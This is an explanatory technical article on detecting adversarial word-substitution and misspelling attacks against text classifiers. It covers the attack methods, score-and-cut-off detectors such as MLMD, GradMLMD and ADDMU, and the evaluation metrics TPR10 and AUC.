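# Detecting adversarial text with a score and a cut-off

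## Adversarial text and what a detector must decide

Adversarial text is text that someone has edited so that a machine classifier mislabels it, although its meaning to a human reader stays the same. Text classifiers filter spam, rate products by the tone of their reviews and hide toxic comments, so spammers, sellers and abusive commenters have a reason to make such edits. One defence is a detector, a separate program that computes a score for each incoming sentence and flags the sentence when the score reaches a fixed cut-off. Tuck and Verma (2025) report in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* that attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time against transformers, the neural networks behind current language models.

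### The victim model and the attacked sentence

The classifier under attack is the victim model, written $f$. For a sentence $x$ it returns a confidence vector, which holds one probability for each possible label. The probabilities add up to 1, and the predicted label is the one with the highest:

$$z(x) = \arg\max_y f(x)_y$$

An adversarial example is an altered version $x'$ of a sentence $x$ that keeps the same meaning but for which $z(x') \neq z(x)$. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also requires the victim model to have labelled the original correctly, since otherwise the attacker gains nothing. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) splits "the same meaning" into three conditions: people give both versions the same label, people judge the two to mean the same, and the new version reads as natural, grammatical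 language.

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) attacked RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they had trained further to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. The model labelled "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. The attack replaced two words, giving "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the model labelled the result negative with 56.3% confidence.

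Both substitutes are dictionary synonyms, one for "smart" as in a smart remark and the other for "sweet" as in sweet-smelling. A reader can probably still guess that the reviewer liked the film, but the third condition clearly fails and the second is doubtful. Studies differ on how often attacks keep the meaning. Jin and colleagues found that human judges gave the original and attacked versions of a film-review sentence the same label 92% of the time. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, tested the same attack on three datasets. Their annotators named the right sentiment for 90 to 96% of the original sentences but only 79 to 83% of the attacked ones. Some sentences counted as adversarial examples in tests of detectors have therefore changed meaning for human readers too.

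### How attacks choose what to change

An attack needs a way to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. The five attacks below are often used to test detectors, and all of them can work by sending sentences to the victim model and observing the confidences it returns.

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence in the correct label $y$ falls:

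$$I(w_i) = f(x)_y - f(x \text{ without } w_i)_y$$

If deleting a word is enough to flip the label, a further term raises that word's importance. Starting with the most important word, TextFooler collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those with the same part of speech, and drops any that change the sentence's meaning too much according to an automatic similarity measure. If any remaining candidate flips the label, TextFooler takes the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most and moves to the next word. On film-review sentences, this cut the accuracy of BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words on average.

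PWWS, the attack on the romantic comedy, replaces words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. For each word, PWWS computes the saliency, which is how much confidence falls when an "unknown" marker replaces the word, and how much confidence falls when the most damaging synonym replaces it. It rescales the saliencies to add up to 1, multiplies the two quantities, and replaces words in descending order of the product until the label changes. It replaces names of people and places with other names of the same type.

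Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, uses BERT to predict words that can replace a word in a sentence or be inserted next to it. The predicted words fit the grammar but can change the meaning. For example, BERT may well predict "bad" as a replacement for "good" in "the food was good". BAE therefore filters the predictions with an automatic similarity measure, and filters replacements by part of speech as well. When BAE only replaced words, human annotators identified the original sentiment in 84 to 85% of cases, slightly more often than with TextFooler.

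The other two attacks work mainly on letters. A word-based classifier has a fixed dictionary and treats everything outside it as the same "unknown" word, so a typing error can make a word unknown to the classifier even though a reader still recognises it. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) uses this in an attack called DeepWordBug. The attack scores words by their effect on the output, then changes the top-ranked ones by swapping two letters, as in "heart" to "herat", or by substituting, deleting or inserting one.

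The attack in *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) first finds the sentences that contribute most to a document's label, then ranks the words within them. It tries five edits on each word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike or neighbouring character ("fo0lish"), and replacing the whole word with a similar one. It keeps the edit that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label. Against Amazon's commercial sentiment service, the attack succeeded on every film review in the test. A spelling checker placed in front of the classifier removes many of these edits, which is one reason much detection work concentrates on whole-word attacks.

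### Detecting an attack and resisting it

A defender can try to make the victim model label attacked text correctly, usually by training it on adversarial examples. A detector leaves the victim model unchanged and only flags inputs that look attacked. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* that a detector can be added to a system already in use without affecting the victim model's predictions, whereas adversarial training often reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary sentences.

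Rejecting an input makes most sense when the system can do without it. Yoo and colleagues give the example of a company that classifies reviews to learn what its customers think. A review altered by an attacker doesn't show what customers think, so even a correct label would distort the statistics, and the company is better off discarding it. If every message needs an answer, a person still has to handle the ones the detector flags.

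Detection is not necessarily easier than classification. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to all attacks within a distance $\epsilon$ can be used to build a classifier robust to all attacks within $\epsilon/2$. Given a suspicious input, the classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. If the suspicious input is at most $\epsilon/2$ from a clean original, the search will succeed because the original itself qualifies. Any input it finds lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, and at that range the detector accepts only inputs with the right label. The search is infeasible in practice, but the theorem can be used to check published claims. Of 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier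 far more robust than any known. Tests of text detectors mostly support a more modest claim, that the detector catches the output of certain named attacks.

### The decision rule and the missing original

Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, write the general form of a detector as a score $s$, which maps a sentence to a number, and a cut-off $\gamma$:

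$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(x) \geq \gamma \\ 0 & \text{if } s(x) < \gamma \end{cases}$$

An output of 1 means "adversarial" and 0 means "clean". For some scores, including the one Colombo and colleagues propose, low values suggest adversarial text. Reversing the sign of these scores lets the same rule apply.

The defender receives only one sentence and does not know whether an earlier version exists. With the original, detection would be almost trivial, since the defender could run both versions through the victim model and see whether the labels differ. The defender also lacks the true label, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *RTD-Guard*. The attacker chose which words to change by their effect on that label, but the defender can only rank words by their importance for the label that the attack produced, and this ranking can be quite different from the attacker's.

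The model's confidence on the incoming sentence is also not enough to identify an attack. It was low for the attacked comedy sentence, at 56.3%. However, Ren and colleagues show a news item that their victim model classified as science and technology with 74.25% confidence. After the attack changed "nuclear" to "atomic", the model classified it as world news with 86.66% confidence. A rule that flagged low confidence would have been more likely to flag the clean version than the attacked one.

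So the defender needs something else to compare the input with. Mozes and colleagues replace rare words in the input with more common words of similar meaning, then use the drop in the model's confidence in its first predicted label as the score. In the comedy sentence, this happened to restore the original words "smart" and "sweet". The model returned to 99.9% positive, and its confidence in "negative" fell from 0.563 to about 0.001, giving a score of about 0.562. The method does not depend on recovering the original words. An older system called DISP rewrote the same attacked sentence as "the little odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the label still returned to positive, at 79.3%. Detectors of this kind rely on attacked sentences being less stable under small edits than clean ones.

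### Three kinds of text to keep apart

Descriptions of detectors mention several sorts of supposedly normal text, and it is easy to take one for another.

Local samples are sentences that the defender makes from the input. Zhang and colleagues, for example, hide one word at a time and use a masked language model, which is trained to fill such gaps from context, to replace it. Each sample therefore differs from the input by at most one word. The defender doesn't need a collection of clean sentences to make these samples, but the samples may not be clean either. If an attacker changed five words, a sample with one word replaced still contains at least four of the changes.

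The victim model learned its task from training sentences, which are real sentences by other writers. Some detectors compare the input with its neighbours, the training sentences for which the model computes similar internal values. A neighbour of the comedy sentence might be praise for a different film. Yoo and colleagues use all the training sentences of each class together to estimate where normal inputs lie, and treat an input far from them as suspect.

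Before the detector goes into service, the defender sets the cut-off $\gamma$ using a held-out set of sentences kept back from training. Mozes and colleagues chose $\gamma$ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of the clean sentences in such a set. The detector does not compare incoming sentences with the held-out ones; it uses only the resulting value of $\gamma$. Some defenders add attacked sentences to the set, which affects how well the cut-off works against an unfamiliar attack.

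A single detector may use more than one of these. The method of Mozes and colleagues makes a local sample, uses the training text for word frequencies but not for neighbours, and sets its cut-off using held-out sentences.

### Hits, false alarms and AUC

Suppose a detector has scored ten sentences, five clean and five adversarial, with higher scores more suspicious. The numbers are invented.

| Sentences | Detection scores |
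|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 |
| Adversarial | 0.15, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 |

At a cut-off of 0.30, the detector flags four of the five adversarial examples, a true-positive rate of 80%, and one of the five clean sentences, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the cut-off to 0.50 removes the false positive but makes the detector miss the adversarial example that scored 0.40, so the true-positive rate drops to 60%.

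Because the two rates move together, a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate beside it. Many papers fix the latter at 10% and report the share of adversarial examples caught there, a figure known as TPR10. Five clean sentences are too few to hit 10% exactly: the false-positive rate can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. (Yoo and colleagues describe the true-positive rate as the share of flagged sentences that are truly adversarial. That quantity is normally called precision, and it depends on how common attacks are in the test.)

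AUC does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. The table has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The adversarial example at 0.15 scores higher than three clean sentences, the one at 0.40 scores higher than four, and the remaining three score higher than all five. That makes 22 of the 25 pairs, an AUC of 0.88. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The name stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves. A high AUC shows that a good cut-off may exist for the test sentences, but the defender still has to find it before the attacks arrive.

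## Why an attacked sentence is less stable than a clean one

Researchers give two reasons to expect attacked sentences to be less stable under small edits than clean ones. The boundary explanation is that attacks stop searching as soon as the label changes, which leaves the sentence just past the decision boundary. The off-manifold conjecture is that the attacked sentence no longer lies in the region that ordinary writing occupies. Both can be true of the same sentence, but they lead to different predictions about which attacks a detector will miss.

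### Stopping at the decision boundary

An attack such as TextFooler has no reason to continue once the label flips, since further replacements cost queries and put the meaning at risk. The sentence therefore tends to end up with a small margin, the gap between the confidence in the predicted label and in the runner-up:

$$m(x) = f(x)_{z(x)} - \max_{y \neq z(x)} f(x)_y$$

The attacked comedy sentence was 56.3% negative and 43.7% positive, a margin of 0.126, so an edit that moves slightly more than 0.063 of probability back to "positive" restores the old label. The clean version was 99.9% positive, a margin of 0.998, so an edit would have to move almost 0.5 to change its label. Masking a word the attacker inserted will often restore the attacked sentence's old label, because the inserted words caused the flip. Masking an unrelated word may also be enough.

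Bell, Geyer and colleagues give a precise definition of this kind of stability in *Persistent Classification* (2024). A point $x$ is $(\gamma, \sigma)$-stable if random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves its label unchanged with probability at least $\gamma$ (a probability here, not the cut-off):

$$P\big[z(x + \eta) = z(x)\big] \geq \gamma, \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

In experiments on handwritten digits and photographs, adversarial images kept their label under noise much less reliably than natural ones. Stability here is measured by the share of noisy copies that keep the label, not directly by the distance to the boundary. Next to a flat boundary, about half of the copies keep it. Fewer do in a narrow pocket surrounded by another class, even if the nearest boundary is no closer. Words can't be changed by a small amount of noise, so text detectors use local samples instead.

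### Leaving the region of ordinary text

A language model turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Most such lists don't correspond to anything a person would write. Researchers think ordinary sentences fill only a thin region of the space of possible lists, called the manifold, and conjecture that attacks push sentences off it. The idea came from research on images, where later work found some adversarial examples on the manifold as well, so the conjecture describes only a tendency.

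Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested the conjecture on text. They trained a generator, a network that produces artificial embeddings, to imitate the embeddings of clean sentences. For a new sentence with embedding $t$, they drew a number of artificial embeddings, kept the closest one, $\hat{t}$, and measured the distance to it:

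$$d(t) = \lVert t - \hat{t} \rVert_2$$

One experiment compared three versions of film reviews from the IMDB dataset: the clean review, the review after BERT-Attack (which, like BAE, uses BERT to propose replacements), and the review with the same proportion of words replaced by random synonyms. For all three language models tested, the attacked reviews lay clearly farther from the manifold than the clean ones. The reviews with random synonyms were almost the same distance from it as the clean ones, so word replacement alone does not explain the shift.

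Moving an embedding back to the manifold often restores the correct label too. TextFooler cut RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB to 1.0%. When Nguyen and Luu replaced each embedding $t$ with $\hat{t}$ before classification, accuracy under the same attack was 66.8%, and accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed.

This experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. Nguyen and Luu model the manifold as a set of disconnected clusters, and the victim model classifies sentences using the same embeddings. If the clusters roughly follow the labels, a sentence that lies between two of them is both off the manifold and near the decision boundary. BERT-Attack also stops when the label flips, which tends to leave the attacked sentence near the boundary.

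### What happens when a word is masked or replaced

The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict for particular edits and sentences.

| Case | Boundary explanation | Off-manifold conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Mask a word in an attacked sentence | The label often flips back, because the margin is small | The sentence moves, but not necessarily towards ordinary text |
| Replace the word with one that fits the context | Helps about as much as masking | Helps more, because it pulls the sentence towards ordinary text |
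| Attacked sentence with high confidence | Stable, so the detector misses it | Still unstable |
| Clean but ambiguous sentence | Unstable, so the detector flags it | Already ordinary text, so a fitting replacement moves it little |

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on the first two rows. They justify their mask-and-refill detector by the off-manifold conjecture. When they left out the refilling on AG News, a dataset of news items in four topics, accuracy fell by only about 1 to 5%. With BERT as the victim model and TextFooler as the attack, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.1%. Refilling therefore helps by pulling the sentence back towards ordinary text, but most of the signal remains without it. Zhang and colleagues say TextFooler is easy to detect because its examples lie close to the decision boundary.

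### Measuring the shift inside the model

Tuck and Verma, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, start from the boundary explanation and ask whether the instability also shows up in the embedding. They take the average of the vectors that the model's last layer produces for the pieces of a text $T$, and call it $e(T)$. Then they mask one word $w_k$, compute the new average $\tilde{e}_k$, and take the cosine distance between the two:

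$$s_k = 1 - \frac{e(T) \cdot \tilde{e}_k}{\lVert e(T) \rVert_2 \, \lVert \tilde{e}_k \rVert_2}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The sensitivity $s_k$ is 0 if masking the word leaves the direction of the embedding unchanged, and it rises as the angle grows. The formula does not contain the label, so a word can have high sensitivity even if masking it does not change the prediction.

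Tuck and Verma tested 18 combinations of three datasets (IMDB, AG News and Yelp business reviews), three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug) and two victim models (RoBERTa and DeBERTa). They kept only attacks that had succeeded. In each text they masked 20 words, one at a time, and chose the words in four ways. Gradient attribution picks the words whose input vectors most affect the model's loss when they change slightly. Attention rollout picks words using the weights with which the model combines information from different words, and Grad-SAM multiplies such weights by their gradients. The last method picks words at random.

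| How the words were chosen | Average ratio, attacked to clean | Mean sensitivity, attacked | Mean sensitivity, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.880 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Gradient attribution | 1.932 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Grad-SAM | 1.836 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Attention rollout | 1.912 | 0.028 | 0.014 |

Averaged over the four methods, attacked text was 1.89 times as sensitive as clean text, and was more sensitive in 88.9% of the experiments. These figures compare group averages, but a cut-off has to separate individual sentences, and two groups can overlap heavily even when one average is nearly double the other.

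The random row is the most informative because its ratio is only slightly lower than that of gradient attribution, which does find the attacker's words. On Yelp with RoBERTa, when the attacker had changed at most six words, over 80% of the changed words were among gradient attribution's top 20. If only the changed words were unstable, gradient attribution should give a much higher ratio than random masking. The whole sentence has probably become unstable, so masking a word the attacker left unchanged also shifts the embedding more than usual. A defender who cannot compute gradients could therefore still measure the effect by masking words at random.

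Text length weakens this conclusion somewhat. The median AG News item has 44 words by Yoo and colleagues' count, so 20 random words cover nearly half of it and will include many of the altered ones. This matters less for IMDB, where the median is 161 words. Unlike Nguyen and Luu, Tuck and Verma also had no comparison group with random synonyms, so odd wording may account for part of the ratio.

The final detector is a neural network with about 257,000 parameters, not a cut-off applied to the average sensitivity. It takes as input the sensitivity and importance score of each selected word, in order. Training it requires several thousand sentences marked as clean or attacked. Across the 18 combinations, its accuracy averages 88.5% when the words are chosen by gradient and 77.5% when they are chosen at random, compared with 50% for guessing.

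Part of that gap may come from the importance scores and not from the sensitivities, which could explain why it appears despite the nearly equal ratios. The network receives the importance of each word when gradients are used, but with random choice every selected word has an importance of 1, so the scores only indicate which words were picked.

A trained detector can also do poorly on attacks it hasn't seen. A network trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate) of 0.943 on that attack, but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. A network trained on TextFooler, however, did slightly better on DeepWordBug (0.915) than on TextFooler itself (0.904). Attacked text may be unstable in general, but the pattern of instability differs enough between attacks that a network trained on only one can misclassify text from another.

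### Attacks that do not stop at the boundary

If attacked sentences are unstable mainly because the attack stopped early, an attacker can remove the instability by continuing. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *ADDMU* and test it. They first examined the detector of Yoo and colleagues, which flags inputs far from the training sentences. The attacked sentences it caught had small margins on average, and those it missed had much larger ones. Yin and colleagues concluded that the detector was recognising closeness to the boundary, not signs of an attack.

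They then built far-boundary adversarial examples by adding a condition to existing attacks. The altered sentence $x'$ must change the label, and the victim model must also give the new label a confidence of at least $\epsilon$:

$$z(x') \neq z(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x')_{z(x')} \geq \epsilon$$

The attack keeps replacing words until it meets both conditions or runs out of candidates. Yin and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.9 for SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), Yelp and AG News, and to 0.7 for SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They chose these values so that the model's average confidence would be about the same on attacked sentences as on clean ones.

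One example is a post claiming that the Steelers, an American football team, "still rock". Changing "rock" to "trembles" flips the label at 57% confidence. Also changing "still" to "again" raises the confidence in the wrong label to 95%. Sometimes a different choice of word raises the confidence without more edits. In a news item about a video game awards show, the ordinary attack and the far-boundary attack each replace one word, but the ordinary attack reaches 57% confidence and the far-boundary attack reaches 90%.

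The extra condition hinders the attacker only slightly. On SST-2, TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.1% to 94.8%, and the average number of queries rose from 95 to 108. Success rates fell more for weaker attacks, such as BAE, which went from 58.9% to 52.2% on the same dataset. Human raters scored how well the attacked sentences kept their meaning from 1 to 5, and the SST-2 average was 3.96 for ordinary attacks and 3.90 for far-boundary ones. Grammatical errors increased only slightly.

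Detection performance fell much more. The table shows TPR10 for TextFooler against BERT, first for the ordinary attack and then for the far-boundary version. The "low confidence" baseline flags sentences that the victim model classifies with little certainty.

| Detector | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 64.0% → 31.2% | 95.2% → 82.0% | 73.9% → 66.0% |
| Yoo and colleagues | 62.9% → 31.9% | 96.0% → 71.9% | 72.0% → 31.5% |
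| Mozes and colleagues | 62.9% → 61.8% | 83.0% → 84.8% | 67.1% → 72.2% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% → 62.0% | 99.2% → 97.5% | 78.7% → 72.8% |

On the ordinary attack, the low-confidence baseline matches or nearly matches the more elaborate detector of Yoo and colleagues. This supports the boundary explanation, because much of the information the detector used was present in the confidence alone.

Yin and colleagues describe the earlier detectors as "worse than random guess" on far-boundary examples, which overstates the failure. They base this on F1 scores below 50, such as 45.0 for Yoo and colleagues' detector on SST-2. A coin flip scores 50 because it flags half of all clean sentences, but these detectors were limited to 10% false positives, and a random detector with that limit would score about 17. That SST-2 detector's AUC on far-boundary examples was 81.5%, down from 86.5% but still far above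 chance. The attacker does, however, pass a strict cut-off about twice as often as before.

The method of Mozes and colleagues replaces rare words, and it remained effective against TextFooler because a longer search tends to insert more of them. But its TPR10 on SST-2 fell from 37.6% to 20.4% against the far-boundary version of BAE, which uses words that fit the context. In earlier tests on IMDB, Yoo and colleagues also let attacks continue past the boundary and reported a milder effect. The AUC of their own detector fell by 2.8 to 5.2 points, and that of Mozes and colleagues' method rose slightly.

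### Scoring uncertainty behind a confident answer

In response, Yin and colleagues propose a detector, also called ADDMU. It is based on the off-manifold conjecture that a model can give a label a high probability and still be unreliable on that input, because its training data contained nothing similar. The detector checks for this hidden uncertainty in two ways.

Data uncertainty measures what happens when the input changes. The detector makes $N$ local samples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ by masking each token (a word or part of a word) with a fixed probability, and averages the confidence that the originally predicted label loses:

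$$DU(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(1 - f(x_i)_{z(x)}\big)$$

In an invented example, two sentences both start at 95% confidence. On four masked copies of the first, the model's confidence in the original label is 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91, so the sentence's data uncertainty is 0.06. On four copies of the second, the confidence is 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.35, so its data uncertainty is 0.35. For most datasets, Yin and colleagues used 100 copies, 25 each at masking rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. Masking at these rates removes several words at once from all but the shortest sentences, so it can reveal that a label is unstable even if it stays the same when any single word is removed.

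Model uncertainty measures what happens when the model changes and the input stays the same. The detector runs the sentence through the victim model ten times, each time switching off a random 20% of its internal units, a technique known as dropout. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of label $i$ in run $j$, $\bar{p}_i$ is its average over the $M$ runs, and $C$ is the number of labels, then

$$MU(x) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} (p_{ij} - \bar{p}_i)^2$$

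Data uncertainty and model uncertainty are on different scales, so the detector converts each to a p-value, the share of clean reference sentences with an uncertainty at least as high. It then multiplies the two p-values. If 4% of clean sentences have data uncertainty at least as high as a given sentence's, and 10% have model uncertainty at least as high, the product is 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004. A low product makes a sentence suspicious. The detector needs no training on attacked text, although Yin and colleagues used 100 attacked sentences per dataset to choose settings such as the masking rates.

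Masking accounts for a good part of the improvement. When Yin and colleagues averaged the score of Yoo and colleagues' detector over randomly masked copies, its TPR10 on far-boundary TextFooler examples rose from 31.5% to 61.5% on Yelp and from 71.9% to 90.8% on AG News. It rose only from 31.9% to 36.6% on SST-2, and fell on SNLI. SNLI sentences average only about eight words, and removing one word can destroy the relation that the model is supposed to judge. On SNLI's far-boundary TextFooler examples, data uncertainty alone caught 31.6%, model uncertainty alone 60.2%, and the combination 53.6%.

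ADDMU still has this problem in some settings. With RoBERTa as the victim model on SST-2, its TPR10 against TextFooler fell from 78.4% to 54.6% when the attack continued past the boundary, slightly below the low-confidence baseline's 55.3%. On AG News with the same model, it still caught 88.6%, compared with 30.5% for the baseline. Far-boundary examples therefore keep some instability, as the off-manifold conjecture predicts, but the amount depends on the victim model and the task.

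### Clean sentences that are just as unstable

These scores measure instability, not the attacker's edits themselves, and some attacked sentences are stable for reasons other than confidence, because the edits changed their actual sentiment. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel attacked sentences from SST-2. Among the BAE examples that ADDMU missed, 59.7% had changed sentiment for human readers too, compared with 13.6% among those it caught. In one missed example, the attack changed a film's "bright sheen" to a "bad sheen". This is an ordinary negative phrase that the model labels correctly, so there is no reason for it to be unstable.

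Clean sentences can also be unstable. The classifier had 71% confidence in its label for an unaltered news item about Cisco investing in a Japanese research centre, and 95% for the far-boundary version. A detector that used only the margin would be more likely to flag the clean version. A review that praises the acting and condemns the plot may also change label when a detector masks one adjective, because the text supports both labels.

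Misclassified sentences are another source of false alarms. In the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues, the clean group is drawn from the whole test set, so it includes sentences that the model misclassified before any attack, while the attacked group does not. The BERT model that Yin and colleagues attacked on SST-2 is 92.4% accurate, so it mislabels about 76 of every 1,000 clean sentences. If most of those are unstable, they could account for much of the 100 false positives allowed at a 10% rate. Each one flagged counts as a detector error, although an operator might be glad to have a person check it.

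## Scores that count how often the label survives rewording

The simplest way to turn this instability into a detection score is to reword the input many times and count how often the victim model's label stays the same. This requires only the label of each reworded version, so it works even when the victim model does not output confidence scores. Masked Language Model-based Detection (MLMD), the mask-and-refill detector of Zhang and colleagues, uses such a count.

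### Masking and refilling one word at a time

For a sentence $x$ of $n$ words, MLMD works in four steps:

1. It makes $n$ copies of the sentence and masks a different word in each.
2. A masked language model, by default RoBERTa, ranks the words that could fill each gap. MLMD keeps the top $k$ candidates, by default three, which gives $n \times k$ local samples.
3. The victim model labels the input and every local sample.
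4. MLMD computes the share of local samples that have the same label as the input.

Let $u_{ij}$ be the sample in which the $j$-th candidate replaces word $i$, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The detection score is then

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[z(u_{ij}) = z(x)\big]$$

A low score suggests that a sentence has been attacked. In an invented example, a 20-word sentence gives 20 × 3 = 60 samples. If a clean sentence keeps its label in 57 of them, its score is 0.95, and if an attacked one keeps it in 33, its score is 0.55. A cut-off of 0.8 would flag only the attacked sentence. In actual tests, the scores of clean AG News items clustered close to 1. Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on a set of clean and attacked sentences, and found that a trained classifier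 did only slightly better.

The formula allows the original word as a candidate. In a clean sentence, RoBERTa will often predict the masked word correctly, and the resulting sample is identical to the input, so it keeps the label automatically. An attacker's odd synonym is much less likely to be among the top three predictions. The score therefore probably measures both how stable the label is and how predictable the words are.

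MLMD does worse on short sentences. With BERT as the victim model, its accuracy was 94 to 98% on AG News, where items average 43 words, but 83 to 90% on SST-2, where sentences average 20. A short sentence gives fewer samples, which makes the score coarser, and each word in it matters more, as it did for ADDMU on SNLI. Length stops helping at some point, since accuracy was 93 to 96% on IMDB, where reviews average 215 words.

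### Why the local samples are only partly clean

Refilling an attacked sentence is only partly the projection back onto the manifold of ordinary text that Zhang and colleagues describe, because each sample repairs at most one word and leaves the attacker's other changes in place. Those changes also affect the refilling, since the masked language model bases its candidates on the context. If "odoriferous" is still in the comedy sentence, the model may produce words that suit a smell better than a film.

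If the attacker changed $m$ words, only $m \times k$ of the $n \times k$ samples replace one of them. Suppose the attacker changed three words in the 20-word sentence above. Nine samples replace an altered word, and the other 51 still contain all three. If only those nine could change label, the score could not fall below 51/60 = 0.85. But the label changed in 27 of the attacked sentence's samples, so at least 18 of the changes came from replacing a word the attacker had not changed.

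A low MLMD score therefore usually means that the label is unstable across the whole sentence, not that the detector has found the altered words. This helps MLMD detect the four attacks in the tests (PWWS, TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug), which all stop once the label changes and so leave the text near the decision boundary. An attack that changes few words but pushes the text far past the boundary could leave the score above the cut-off.

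### GradMLMD counts disagreements on fewer words

For a 20-word sentence, MLMD runs the masked language model 20 times and the victim model 60 times, plus once for the input itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, reduce this cost by masking only the words that are most likely to matter. Their detector, GradMLMD, ranks the words by gradient. If $e_t$ is the input vector of word $t$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, the importance of the word is

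$$I_t = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_t} \mathcal{L}(f(x), z(x)) \big\rVert_2$$

A large value means that the word's vector strongly affects the loss, as in the gradient attribution that Tuck and Verma used. Here, the loss is computed for the predicted label $z(x)$. A single backward pass through the victim model gives the gradients for all the words, but it requires access to the model's internals, whereas MLMD needs only labels.

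GradMLMD then masks and refills the 30% of words with the largest gradients. It also reverses the score by counting the samples whose label differs from the input's:

$$S_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i \in K} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[z(u_{ij}) \neq z(x)\big]$$

Here $K$ is the set of $\lceil rn \rceil$ chosen words, where $r = 0.3$ is the masking rate and the brackets mean rounding up. A high score now suggests that the text is adversarial. The 2025 paper uses the same formula for MLMD, with $r = 1$.

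The formula still divides by $n \times k$, although the detector now makes only about 30% as many samples. The score therefore cannot exceed $\lceil rn \rceil / n$, even if every sample changes label. This limit is 0.30 for a 20-word sentence. Rounding up raises it for very short inputs, to 3/7, or about 0.43, for a seven-word sentence.

This divisor does not appear to be a misprint. Zhang and colleagues report that leaving out words whose samples never change label gives the same scores as MLMD, which is only possible if the divisor stays the same when words are left out.

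The table continues the example. It assumes that the six words with the largest gradients account for two of the clean sentence's three label changes and 15 of the attacked sentence's 27.

| Score | Clean | Attacked | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLMD in 2023, share of labels kept | 57/60 = 0.95 | 33/60 = 0.55 | 1 |
| MLMD in 2025, share of labels changed | 3/60 = 0.05 | 27/60 = 0.45 | 1 |
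| GradMLMD | 2/60 = 0.03 | 15/60 = 0.25 | 0.30 |

A cut-off of 0.35 separates the two sentences in the second row, but no 20-word sentence can reach it with GradMLMD. A defender who changes the masking rate therefore has to choose the cut-off again. Multiplying the old cut-off by 0.3 would not work in general, because the label changes are concentrated in the chosen words. For example, the attacked sentence's score falls from 0.45 to 0.25, whereas multiplying it by 0.3 would give 0.135.

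### How many words matter

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues masked between 10% and 100% of the words in AG News items, chosen at random, and found that detection improved as they masked more words. In 2025, they reported that the F1 score rose sharply until about half of the words were masked and very little after that.

They then looked for words that could be left out. After classifying all the samples, they called a word a non-keyword if at most $\gamma$ of its three samples changed label. For news items attacked with TextFooler, with BERT as the victim model, the share of non-keywords was 45.8% at $\gamma = 0$, 69.9% at $\gamma = 1$ and 85.4% at $\gamma = 2$. Leaving out the non-keywords barely changed the attacked items' scores at $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 2$, it lowered them towards zero, near the scores of clean items.

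Using $\gamma = 1$, Zhang and colleagues conclude that at least 70% of the words hardly affect the result. Leaving them out lowered the F1 score by at most 0.9% across three datasets, four victim models and four attacks. This analysis cannot save any work by itself, because it needs the labels of all the samples, but it shows how much work choosing words well could save.

The figure for $\gamma = 0$ means that about 54% of the words in attacked news items changed the label in at least one of their three samples. TextFooler usually alters far fewer words than that (16.7% on film-review sentences, in the tests by Jin and colleagues), so many of the label changes must come from words that the attacker did not alter, as in the example with 27 changes.

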